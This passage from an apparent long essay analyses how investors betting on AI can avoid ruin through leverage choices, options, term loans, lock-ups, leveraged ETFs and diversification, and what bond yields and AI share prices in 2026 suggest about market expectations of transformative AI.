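| Buys shares with half and keeps half in cash | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Does the same, but spends the cash on shares at $50 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Puts 20% in one-year calls and the rest in cash | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Puts 20% in three-year calls and the rest in cash | 0.83 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Puts 20% in three-year calls and the rest in shares | 0.43 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
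| Buys a fund that resets to 2x leverage daily | 0.17 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Buys a fund that resets to 3x leverage daily | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.04 |

Buying shares without borrowing is the simplest way to survive, and when the price reaches $300 it beats half of the alternatives in the table. The investor gives up the extra gain that leverage would have brought if the price had risen smoothly. They also need nerve, because their investment loses half its value in the first year.

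### Keeping cash to buy after a fall

The investor who spends the reserve at $50 does very well mainly because the path includes a fall to exactly that price. By the formula used earlier, a share with 60% volatility that is certain to triple in three years has a 10% chance of falling to $50 first. An investor who keeps half their money back for that price usually ends up with $2 for each dollar they started with, and averages $2.25. Planning to buy at $75 instead raises the chance of using the cash to 48% and the average to $2.72. Both averages are below the $3 from investing everything at the start.

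Someone who is sure of a forecast should therefore not wait for prices to fall. A reserve makes more sense for an investor who has doubts about the forecast, or who expects other holders' debts to force them to sell. Citadel was in a position to buy from such a seller in July 2026. Brown also cites Dan Ivascyn's team at the investment firm Pimco, which bought subprime mortgage bonds that others were dumping after the 2008 crash. The team's fund grew from $223 million to $121 billion, though new money from clients must account for much of that growth.

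Moontower quotes the former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli on an unnamed trader who kept 80% to 90% of his money in cash. Shkreli said the trader made 20% to 30% a year for over 20 years, and he could not recall a losing quarter. The trader made many tiny trades, an approach that someone with a single forecast about AI cannot copy.

A reserve also lets a borrower meet margin calls. But borrowing a dollar while keeping a dollar in cash gives the same exposure as not borrowing, and the interest on the loan is usually more than the cash earns.

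### What options cost

An option buyer can't receive a margin call, but pays in advance for the time. The price depends mostly on implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula gives the option's market price. At-the-money calls cost roughly

0.4 × σ × √*T*

of the share price, where σ is the implied volatility and *T* is the number of years. Because of the square root, a four-year call costs only about twice as much as a one-year call.

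On November 20, 2026, the day Nvidia fell 14%, it closed at $128.61 and Micron closed at $596.80, according to Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Options Chain* (2026) and *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU) Options Chain* (2026). The next table uses the implied volatilities on these pages to estimate what at-the-money calls cost that day, ignoring interest. The figures for CoreWeave, the data center company, are for May 22 and come from the same site's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) Options Chain* (2026).

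| Share | Time to expiry | Implied volatility | Cost of the call, as a share of the share price | Yearly price rise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12 months | 51% | 20% | 20% |
| Nvidia | 26 months | 49% | 28% | 12% |
| Micron | 13 months | 66% | 27% | 25% |
| Micron | 26 months | 63% | 36% | 15% |
| CoreWeave (May) | 25 months | 82% | 44% | 19% |

Waiting 26 months with Nvidia calls therefore costs about $36 per share, all of which the buyer loses if the share price ends no higher than it began. The CoreWeave call would have cost about $47 in May. By November 27, a CoreWeave share itself cost only $43.47, and implied volatility on short-dated options had risen to 113.6%, according to Options Analysis Suite's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) Volatility Skew* (2026). Options tend to become more expensive after a crash, when an investor with a correct forecast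 most wants to buy them.

An option loses value faster as it nears expiry. If the share price stays at $100 and volatility at 60%, the three-year call from the first table loses about $7 in its first year, $9 in its second and $24 in its third. An investor can avoid the expensive final year by selling the call after one year and buying a new three-year call. Repeating this every year costs about $7 a year while the share price is unchanged, compared with $24 for buying a new one-year call each year.

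Trading costs use up part of the saving. The average gap between buying and selling prices was 10% of the option's price for Nvidia and 25% for Micron, although those averages include many rarely traded contracts. With a 10% gap, replacing the three-year call adds almost $4 a year to the cost.

One trade shows how much the deadline matters. According to Cheddar Flow's *NVDA Options Activity Sees $23.4M Inflow To Call LEAPS*, a large buyer paid $42.80 a share for the right to buy Nvidia at $175 until January 15, 2027. The option had 17 months left, and the share price was about $182. By November 20, 2026, the shares had fallen 29%. The $160 call with the same expiry date, which is always worth more than the $175 call, was on offer for $2.95, so a buyer who still held the $175 call had lost at least 93%.

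AllMind's *Interesting MU Put And Call Options For December 2028* reports the second trade, a Micron call priced at $119 when the share cost $317.44. The buyer had almost three years to buy the share at $390, so Micron had to rise 60% for the buyer to break even at expiry. On November 20, the share was far above that break-even price, even after falling in the summer and autumn. Exercising the option then would have brought $207, a gain of 74%, and selling it would have brought more because it had two years left. But someone who bought the share instead had gained 88% and faced no deadline.

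Shorter-dated options are even riskier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Trader Buys $57 Million in Calls in Bullish February Spread* (2026) reports that on November 9, as one side of a larger trade, a trader bought about $57 million of Nvidia calls with a $195 strike price, expiring on February 19. Eleven days later, Nvidia's share price had to rise 52% in three months just to reach the strike price.

Exchange-listed options last at most about three years, according to Barchart's *how to ride nvidias next 70 rally with one smart options trade*, and the latest expiry on Nvidia is in January 2029. An investor who expects prices to catch up with the forecast in 2030 would have to replace options as they expire or negotiate a custom contract with a bank, and the bank might fail before it has to pay.

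### Loans that the lender cannot call early

Moontower argues that an investor's funding should last as long as the forecast may take to come true, and that a loan the lender revalues daily is unsuitable for a view about the next decade. A few days' price swing can end such a loan. At the end of November 2026, option prices implied that Nvidia would move about 8% in one week, to roughly $136 or $158, according to CFi.CN's *期权交易员预测英伟达本周股价波动8%* (2026). An 8% fall would erase about a third of the equity of a fund with 4x leverage in Nvidia.

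A term loan with no collateral calls works more like a mortgage, where the bank can't demand money just because the price of the house has fallen. On the path in the first table, the 2x investor gains $4 with such a loan instead of losing everything, because the lender has to wait through the first year even though the investor's equity is gone.

The lender will charge for that, because it loses money if the shares are the fund's only assets and end up worth less than the debt. Black-Scholes can price this risk too, since the fund can effectively choose between repaying the loan to keep the shares and handing them over. With 60% volatility, a lender who advances $50 against each $100 share for three years would have to be owed about $71 at the end to break even on average, after adjusting for risk. That is interest of 12.5% a year on top of the rate on safe bonds. The 2x investor would then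 finish with about $4.60 per dollar invested instead of $5, and with 58 cents if the share only recovered to $100.

A call with a strike price far below the share price has much the same effect. Barchart discusses such calls on Nvidia for investors who expect the stock to rise. At 60% volatility, the right to buy a $100 share at $50 for three years costs about $60. If the share is still worth $100 when the option expires, the buyer gets $50 of that back. The other $10 pays for protection against a fall below $50.

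The wording of a loan matters as much as its length. A three-year loan offers little protection if the contract lets the lender ask for more collateral whenever the shares fall.

### Locked-up money and private shares

A fund can also ask its clients to commit their money for years. Moontower compares two firms run by the investor Peter Thiel to illustrate the difference this makes. Founders Fund invests locked-up money in private companies and has been extremely successful. Clarium, his hedge fund, traded in public markets, lost 90% and closed after the 2008 financial crisis. The firms also made very different investments, so the comparison can't show how much the lock-up mattered.

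In a fund without debt, a lock-up mainly stops clients from selling at the bottom. On the path in the first table, a client who leaves after a year takes out 50 cents and misses the rise to $3. The clients who stay still get $3, unless the withdrawals force the fund to sell so many shares that the price falls. They are worse off if the fund also owns assets it can't sell quickly, because it will sell its other assets first.

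A lock-up on clients' money has to last until prices reflect the forecast, which may be later than the manager expects. If every client's commitment ends on the same day, the fund could face a run on that date. Spreading the dates evenly over three years would limit withdrawals to about a third of the money each year. However, clients can't leave a bad manager during the lock-up, and lenders can still demand repayment.

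Private shares, such as that fund's surviving Anthropic stake, offer a different kind of protection. According to Brown, prime brokers won't lend against shares that have transfer restrictions, no ready market and no daily price. That means no broker can seize them to cover a margin loan. But an owner with other debts may still have to sell, probably at a discount. Private shares can also lose value without a new price being published. One that follows the path in the first table has lost half its value after a year.

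### Leveraged exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A leveraged ETF aims to multiply an index's daily return, usually by two or three. The fund does the borrowing, so its investors never receive a margin call and can't lose more than they put in. But the fund has to reset its leverage at the end of every day, which means buying after rises and selling after falls.

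If an index rises 10%, from 100 to 110, and then falls 9.1%, back to 100, a 3x fund gains 30% and then loses 27.3%. That turns $100 into $94.55, a loss of 5.5%.

The main chip index rose 3.90% on December 3, 2026, and fell 6.40% the next day, according to Ehsan, for a total loss of 2.7%. A fund that tripled each day's move would have lost 9.7%, which is more than three times the index's loss (8.2%).

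Over longer periods, the effect depends on volatility. If an index ends at *G* times its starting level after *T* years, a fund with daily leverage *L* ends at about

*G*^*L* × e^(−*L*(*L* − 1)σ²*T*/2)

times its starting value, before fees and interest. A 3x fund on an index with 60% volatility loses about two thirds of its value in a year in which the index ends level. The chip index closed at 10,078.57 on April 23, 2026 and at 10,002.29 on December 3, a fall of less than 1%. Assuming 60% volatility, a 3x fund that tracked it would have lost about half its value.

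The largest real losses came after the June peak. *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Direxion Daily Semiconductor Bull 3X fund (SOXL) fell from $300.77 on June 22 to $30.92 on November 20, a loss of 90%. SOXX, an unleveraged fund that tracks a similar index, lost 43% over the same period. In the first 20 days of November, SOXL lost 60% and SOXX lost 21%. By the formula, the five-month losses imply a volatility of just under 70%.

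SOXL returned roughly three times the index's move each day, as designed. On June 23, the day after the peak, it fell 23.06% while SOXX fell 7.88% (Williams, 2026, *SOXL's 23% Single-Day Collapse Exposes the Real Price of 3X Leverage*). An investor who had bought the index at the peak with a 3x margin loan would have lost everything by November 20, while the SOXL investor would still have had a tenth of the money.

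An investor left with that tenth would struggle to recover the rest. Phillips calculates that from its November 20 level, SOXX needed to rise 77% to regain its June record, while SOXL needed to rise more than ninefold. Even if SOXX rose that 77% perfectly smoothly, SOXL would reach only about 57% of its own record. The daily reset helps when prices move steadily in one direction, because the fund keeps adding to a winning position, but AI shares have seldom risen that steadily.

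On the path in the first table, the 2x fund ends up barely ahead of shares bought without borrowing, and the 3x fund ends up far behind them. Even an investor who knew that the price would triple would do best with daily leverage of about 1.5x, which would turn $1 into about $3.50 before interest and fees. Moontower notes that borrowing costs had risen before the July crash and that leveraged ETFs passed them on to their investors.

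These funds can also deepen a fall that hurts everyone else. A 3x fund has to sell exposure equal to 6% of its equity for each 1% fall in its index. South Korean investors owned about a third of SOXL on November 16, and their stake was worth $5.78 billion, so the whole fund was worth about $17 billion. When chip shares fell 11% on November 20, SOXL had to cut its exposure by roughly $10 billion. A week earlier, the Federal Reserve had warned that daily rebalancing by leveraged funds could worsen market declines. Leveraged funds hold more than $170 billion, according to Phillips.

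### Owning several AI outcomes

An investor who is more confident about the technology than about which companies will profit from it can spread money across several of them. Suppose that one of two companies will triple in value and the other will fail, and the investor can't tell which. Putting $1 into one company gives an even chance of ending with $3 or nothing, while splitting it equally between both guarantees $1.50. The average is the same, but splitting the money removes the risk of losing all of it.

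Spreading also lowers volatility, by an amount that depends on how closely the holdings move together. For *n* equal holdings with volatility σ and correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

A portfolio of four shares, each with 60% volatility, has 53% volatility if the correlation between them is 0.7 and 38% if it is 0.2. If the portfolio is certain to triple in three years, the lower volatility cuts the chance of a wipe-out at 2x leverage from 10% to 5% with a correlation of 0.7 and to 0.3% with a correlation of 0.2.

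Chip shares are closer to the first case. Ehsan compared SOXX, which has about 6% of its money in Nvidia, with another chip fund that has 17%. Over the first week of December, SOXX gained 2.6% and the other fund 0.2%, so the choice of companies made a difference. But on December 4 both fell by more than 6%. Investors would be better diversified if they also owned AI developers, power companies and businesses that use AI, including some that would gain if AI became cheap and chipmakers lost their high profits. Citadel, as Brown describes it, spreads its leverage over thousands of positions and quickly cuts the money it gives to managers who lose more than a small amount. That protects the firm, but it would also force out any manager whose correct forecast took three years to pay off.

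### What caution costs when time is short

Someone who expects transformative AI very soon might object that so much caution wastes the rare opportunity of a correct and unusual forecast. An investor who triples their money could have had nine times as much. If AI will change the economy within a few years, the investor may not get a second chance to use what they have learned, and money that arrives later may be less useful.

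The objection is partly right, because a shorter wait leaves less time for a ruinous fall, which is an argument for some borrowing. Suppose the share with 60% volatility is certain to triple in one year instead of three, and the lender requires 15% equity and sells everything at the first margin call. With 2x leverage, the chance of a margin call is under 1%, and the investor ends up with an average of $4.96 per dollar invested, compared with $3 without borrowing.

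The argument is much weaker for 4x leverage, where the chance of a margin call is 43% even though the price is certain to triple within the year. The average result is $5.38. The extra leverage adds 42 cents to that average and makes a forced sale about 50 times as likely. If the rise takes three years instead, the chance of a call is 20% at 2x and 75% at 4x. The investor therefore needs to be sure when the price will rise, as well as when the technology will arrive.

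Options suit short forecasts better than long ones, because an option with less time to expiry costs less. An investor who puts 80% in shares and 20% in one-year at-the-money calls would turn $1 into about $4.10 if the price tripled within the year. If the price took three years to triple, the calls would expire worthless after the first year, but the shares would still end up worth $2.40. The investor borrows nothing in either case, so no lender could force a sale.

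When the gains come from many bets, caution also reduces growth less than the objection assumes, because half Kelly keeps three quarters of full Kelly's growth rate. An investor with one bet and one deadline has no later bets to make up the difference. If they could achieve something important with nine times their money but little with three times, they might reasonably accept a high risk of ruin, as long as they stake only money they can afford to lose.

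## What market prices say about when transformative AI will arrive

An investor who accepts a high risk of ruin because transformative AI seems close must think that most other investors expect it later. Market prices can help check whether they do. The best-known attempt uses government bonds instead of AI shares and starts from the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

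In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that long-term real interest rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. So do people who expect humanity to be extinct by then. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so interest rates rise.

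In its simplest form, the argument is a formula:

real interest rate = impatience + extinction risk + γ × growth.

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending a year later, extinction risk is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and growth is the yearly growth rate of consumption. γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that is low at first and high later. In the standard model, γ also measures risk aversion.

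Suppose impatience is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues first examined.

Investors who are unsure about AI would push rates up by much less. The next table applies the same formula to each possible outcome. In the middle column, growth may jump from 2% to 30% after five years. In the last column, humanity may die out within ten years.

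| Chance investors give the event | 10-year real yield if the event is a growth boom | 10-year real yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 17.0% | Nobody lends |

A 20% chance of a boom adds only 1.6 percentage points to bond yields, while certainty would add 14. This is because bondholders value a repayment mostly for the futures in which there is no boom and they still need the money. Bond yields are therefore useful for ruling out near-certainty about transformative AI, but poor for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance.

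### Growth and interest rates across countries

To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth a year, the real rate was about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample with more developing countries, they had to estimate real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and the difference was only 0.2 points. When growth forecasts changed over time, real rates moved in the same direction by about half as much on average.

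These results support the view that real rates rise with expected growth, but expected growth explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in real rates, depending on the comparison. The sample also includes no growth rates near 30%. If real rates still rose by half a point for each point of growth at that level, a jump from 2% growth to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, instead of the 28 points implied by a one-for-one relationship.

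Nobody can test the extinction part directly, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or shorter lives. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of a disaster with survivors would lower interest rates instead, because people would save to prepare for it.

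The formula also has exceptions. Uncertainty about future growth makes people save more, which lowers rates. New products can also affect rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If people expect AI to produce a treatment in 2035 that adds 20 healthy years to their lives, they may value money in 2035 more than money now, however rich they expect to be.

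### Real yields in late 2026

At the end of 2022, the US 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6%. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not see a high probability of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, and were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within 10 years.

The 10-year real yield on TIPS, the US government's inflation-linked bonds, has since risen by 1.35 percentage points to 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If AI caused the whole increase, the method behind the table implies that investors now assign about 17 percentage points more probability to a growth boom beginning in five years than they did in 2022. For extinction within ten years, the increase is about 13 points. Even on this generous assumption, investors as a group are far from expecting transformative AI by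 the early 2030s.

Past data support a similar conclusion. Chow and colleagues fitted a line relating real yields to later growth, while warning that they were taking it "far too seriously". On that line, a yield of 1.6% corresponded to US growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. Extending the line to a yield of 2.95% gives growth of about 4% a year, which is strong but far below 30%.

Much of the increase may be unrelated to AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation was not the main cause. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models, which attributed much of the year's rise to expectations of higher short-term interest rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). The models differed on the term premium,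 the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. Investors might expect high short-term rates partly because of an AI boom, so Lawler's comparison does not rule out AI as a cause.

Real yields also move too quickly for beliefs about AI to explain every change. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If fear of extinction alone had caused this rise, investors would have had to raise their estimate of the probability of extinction within ten years by about three percentage points in ten days.

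### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of a bond yield reflects every influence on the economy, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying how yields changed around the release of new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It uses yields on ordinary US government bonds with maturities of one to 30 years and inflation-linked ones with maturities of two to 20 years.

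Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. In the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected unusually large movements in both directions, because some releases would impress investors and others would disappoint them. Instead, they found that the movements were of ordinary size and tended to be downward.

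Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls by repeating the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce such a strong result about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of each release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%.

They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and changed little around the second. If bond investors had been ignoring AI, yields should not have followed the forecasts in this way.

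This result warrants caution. Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders do get early access to new models, but they are unlikely to regularly move the market for US government debt. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. One of the dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The result remains statistically significant when any single date is removed, but not when certain pairs or trios are removed. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields instead rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

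### Why good news about AI might lower yields

If the simple formula is right, falling yields mean that investors came to expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Both extremes make bonds less attractive because nobody would need the repayment. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a γ of 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

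Neither explanation is very convincing. The first requires investors to have lowered their growth expectations most when forecasters thought AI was speeding up. The second would reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. But the 10-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so in the simple formula the chance was too low to fall that far unless it rose again between releases. A change in that chance also could not by itself cause the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds to move relative to each other, as they did.

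Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth if the gains are shared unequally. The economist Caleb Maresca modelled an economy in which AI makes shareholders richer but leaves the people who buy safe bonds worse off. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). A related explanation is that wealthy people save a larger share of what they have, so gains that go mainly to them increase the demand for safe assets.

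The next table shows how much the distribution of gains matters. It lists how much the real interest rate changes when people come to believe that one of three events has a 1% chance of happening each year.

| Event with a 1% yearly chance | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | +1.0 points | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |
| Bond buyers can consume 50% more | +0.3 points | +0.6 points | +0.8 points |
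| Bond buyers can consume 25% less | −0.3 points | −0.8 points | −2.1 points |

In the last row, total growth could still be very fast if the gains went to people who don't buy bonds. Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the rich have more influence on interest rates, and that the economy could not grow 30% a year without benefiting most people. The first reply fails if the people who gain from AI mostly trade shares rather than bonds.

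Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation based on taxes. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only slightly more, so it is better able to repay its debts. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If this were the main cause, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it changed little.

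Concern about who will control AI could also push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that AI will take over people's work and that the richest households will control most of the AI workers. Households then compete to own capital before AI arrives, and accept a low return from using it because it will also entitle them to AI labor. Lenders give up that advantage, so they demand higher interest. In the model, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

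In the later of two papers, Maresca writes that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", as quoted by the newsletter publisher Blockworks. If expecting the same technology could send interest rates to zero or to 16%, a 3% rate on its own is weak evidence of when investors expect it to arrive.

### AI shares as insurance

Share prices may seem a more direct guide, since investors would not pay so much for AI companies unless they expected large profits. But people also pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies this idea to AI shares. (AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface, working from Chen's outline.)

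In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. When a leap happens, the economy immediately grows by half, but ordinary households' share of it is cut in half, so their consumption falls by 25%. Most of the gains go to founders and early investors, whose stakes the public cannot buy. But dividends from listed AI companies also more than triple, so ordinary investors buy AI shares as protection against losing their livelihoods to AI.

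Suppose the leap has a 1% chance of happening this year, and an AI share pays $320 at the end of the year if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. The average payment is $102.20. With the paper's γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to households after the leap, because they are poorer, so they would pay as much for this share as for a guaranteed $106.80. They buy the share even though they expect to earn about 4% less on it than on a safe investment, for the same reason homeowners buy fire insurance.

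In the multi-year version of Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of the leap makes the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares. High AI share prices could therefore mean that investors see a small chance of a frightening outcome, even if they expect neither AI soon nor high returns. The possibility of extinction reduces the effect, because AI shares can't insure investors against an outcome that kills them.

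The paper shows that this is possible but offers little evidence that it happens. Investors who mainly wanted insurance would presumably keep their investments when AI companies reported poor sales, unless the news also made the leap seem less likely. Those who sold in autumn 2026 looked more like people who had bought because they expected profits and then lost confidence in them.

### What shares add to bonds

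Share prices can help show which companies investors expect to gain from AI, which bond yields cannot. If chipmakers' shares rise while software companies' shares fall, investors probably expect AI spending to help chipmakers at the expense of software companies, without necessarily expecting total growth to change. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, however, neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved consistently around AI releases.

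The overall level of share prices is a poor guide to timelines, partly because faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. In the simplest model, the price of a share in the whole economy is its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. With impatience of 1% and a γ of 2, growth of 2% means an interest rate of 5% and a price of 33 times the dividend. If expected growth rises to 3%, the interest rate rises to 7% and the price falls to 25 times the dividend. With a γ of 1, the two effects cancel out and the price stays the same. Extinction would make shares worthless, and governments might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI. Until recently, investors could not buy shares in the leading AI developers on the stock market.

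Share and bond prices are more informative together than separately. The table gives the most natural AI explanation for each of the four combinations, although other news could produce any of them.

| | Real yields rise | Real yields fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares rise | Investors expect fast growth that benefits most people | Investors expect AI owners to gain while others lose, or want insurance |
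| AI shares fall | Investors fear extinction | Investors expect less from AI |

In autumn 2026, AI shares fell sharply while real yields were high and, for part of November, rising. Higher interest rates are a simpler explanation for this combination than fear of extinction, which few observers blamed. Higher rates make all distant profits less valuable and data centers more expensive to finance.

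Companies' spending is another source of evidence. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates the growth that would justify technology companies' investment in AI, using data on that investment and industry forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected growth with much uncertainty. This suggests that the people building data centers are more optimistic than the people buying bonds. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center podcast, 2026).

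### A trillion dollars on the table

Chow and colleagues thought low real yields meant either that transformative AI is a long way off or that investors are badly wrong and someone can profit by betting that yields will rise. In their post, they estimated that in the second case there was "easily $1 trillion lying on the table" in US government bonds alone. That is plausible, since a 3% fall in the price of about $32 trillion of debt would come to roughly $1 trillion. With so much to gain, they argued, informed traders should already have sold bonds until yields rose, so low yields are evidence against short timelines.

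Those traders would face the same dangers as anyone else who is right too soon. Suppose a 30-year inflation-linked bond makes a single payment at maturity and yields 2%. It costs about 55 cents for each dollar it will pay. If the yield rises to 5%, the price falls to 22 cents, and someone who shorted the bond makes 59%. But if the yield first falls to 1%, the price rises by 35%, and a fund that shorted $3 of bonds for each dollar of equity would lose everything. Swings of one percentage point are not unusual. In 2022, the 10-year real yield went from below −1% in March to 1.6% in December.

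The bet may also take decades to pay off. Other investors might not change their minds until the technology exists, and meanwhile a short seller has to keep paying the bond's yield to the lender. Clients who withdraw after losses, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model, would not wait that long. A bet on extinction pays off only if other investors start to fear it while there is still time to spend the money.

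Someone who bet on higher yields at the end of 2022 was right about the direction, but a rise from 1.6% to 2.95% lowers the price of a 10-year bond by only about 13%. That is a gain for the investor of roughly 3% a year before costs. By contrast, the main chip index gained 32% in 2026 alone, even after the autumn crash. People with short timelines had a good reason to buy AI shares and leave bonds alone, so bond prices may barely reflect what they believed.

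A safer way to make the same bet is to borrow at a fixed rate for a long time and spend the money. Chow and colleagues suggested that donors could do this to pay for AI safety research. If the lender cannot call the loan early, the borrower only has to keep up the payments. Borrowing this way was a much better deal in early 2022, when real rates were below zero, than it is now that they are almost 3%.

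However, the efficient-market argument does not depend entirely on professional traders. If most wealthy people expected to be many times richer by 2035, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise without anyone trying to correct a wrong price. Real yields of about 3% are therefore fairly good evidence that most people with money do not expect to share in an early boom. They are weaker evidence that no boom is coming, because, as Todd found, the public has underestimated AI progress by more than experts have.

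### Telling late arrival from a slow market

A single low yield fits both of Chow and colleagues' possibilities equally well. Changes in yields over time could help tell the two apart, if transformative AI raises rates at all.

| | Investors are right that AI will arrive late | Investors are wrong and AI will arrive early |
|---|---|---|
| After surprising AI progress | Yields adjust within days, then stop | Yields barely react, then rise for months or years |
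| Betting on public timeline forecasts | Earns nothing extra on average | Earns repeated profits |
| Bonds that mature after the forecast date | Yields stay ordinary as the date approaches | Yields stay ordinary at first, then jump |

The strongest evidence that markets are slow to price in AI timelines would be a long rise in real yields that came several months after public timeline forecasts improved. In an efficient market, there would be no such delay for investors to exploit. The rise would also have to be largest for bonds that mature after the forecast date and appear in other rich countries, since an AI boom would affect them too. A rise confined to US bonds would suggest that US interest rate policy or government borrowing was the cause.

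Andrews and Farboodi's results are evidence against the simplest kind of slow market, because yields moved around AI releases and did not start rising in the following six weeks. But yields moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predicted, and the study ends in December 2025, before the largest advances. The rise in real yields during 2026, when AI progress beat most forecasts, is consistent with either a slow market catching up or an ordinary tightening of monetary policy.

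Yields on short and long bonds favour the ordinary explanation. In early December 2026, the two-year US government bond yielded 4.86% and the 10-year bond 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Investors were therefore locking in about 5.1% a year for the eight years from late 2028 to late 2036, barely more than for the next two years. These yields include expected inflation, which had hardly changed during the year. If investors had been confident that an AI boom would begin around 2030 and that they would share in its gains, they would have demanded a much higher yield for the later years.

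## What one investor's positions and returns say about a forecast

Bond yields combine the views of millions of people, most of whom have no strong opinion about AI. An investor who has staked money on a forecast does have a strong opinion, but their returns and holdings are less certain evidence than they appear. Whether the investor gets rich or goes broke depends on luck and borrowing as well as on the forecast, and their disclosed holdings may be too incomplete to show what they believe.

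### Does a collapse mean the forecast was wrong?

Suppose an observer thinks a $100 share is equally likely to triple in three years or to end that period back at $100. A fund buys the share with 4x leverage and loses everything. By the earlier formula, the chance of ruin is 48% if the share will triple and 86% if it will end at $100.

The observer can combine these two figures using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability. Among 200 such funds, 100 with a correct forecast and 100 with a wrong one, 48 of the first group and 86 of the second would fail. Funds with a correct forecast make up 48 of the 134 failures, or 36%, so the collapse should lower the observer's confidence that the forecast is correct from 50% to 36%.

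| Leverage | Chance of a wipe-out if the share will triple | Chance of a wipe-out if it will end where it began | Chance that a failed fund had a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1% | 11% | 10% |
| 2x | 10% | 41% | 20% |
| 3x | 32% | 74% | 30% |
| 4x | 48% | 86% | 36% |

The more a fund borrowed, the weaker its failure is as evidence against its forecast, because a fund with that much debt could easily have failed even if the forecast was right. How likely an observer thought the forecast was beforehand often matters more. Someone who gave it a 10% chance should lower that to 6% after a fund with 4x leverage collapses.

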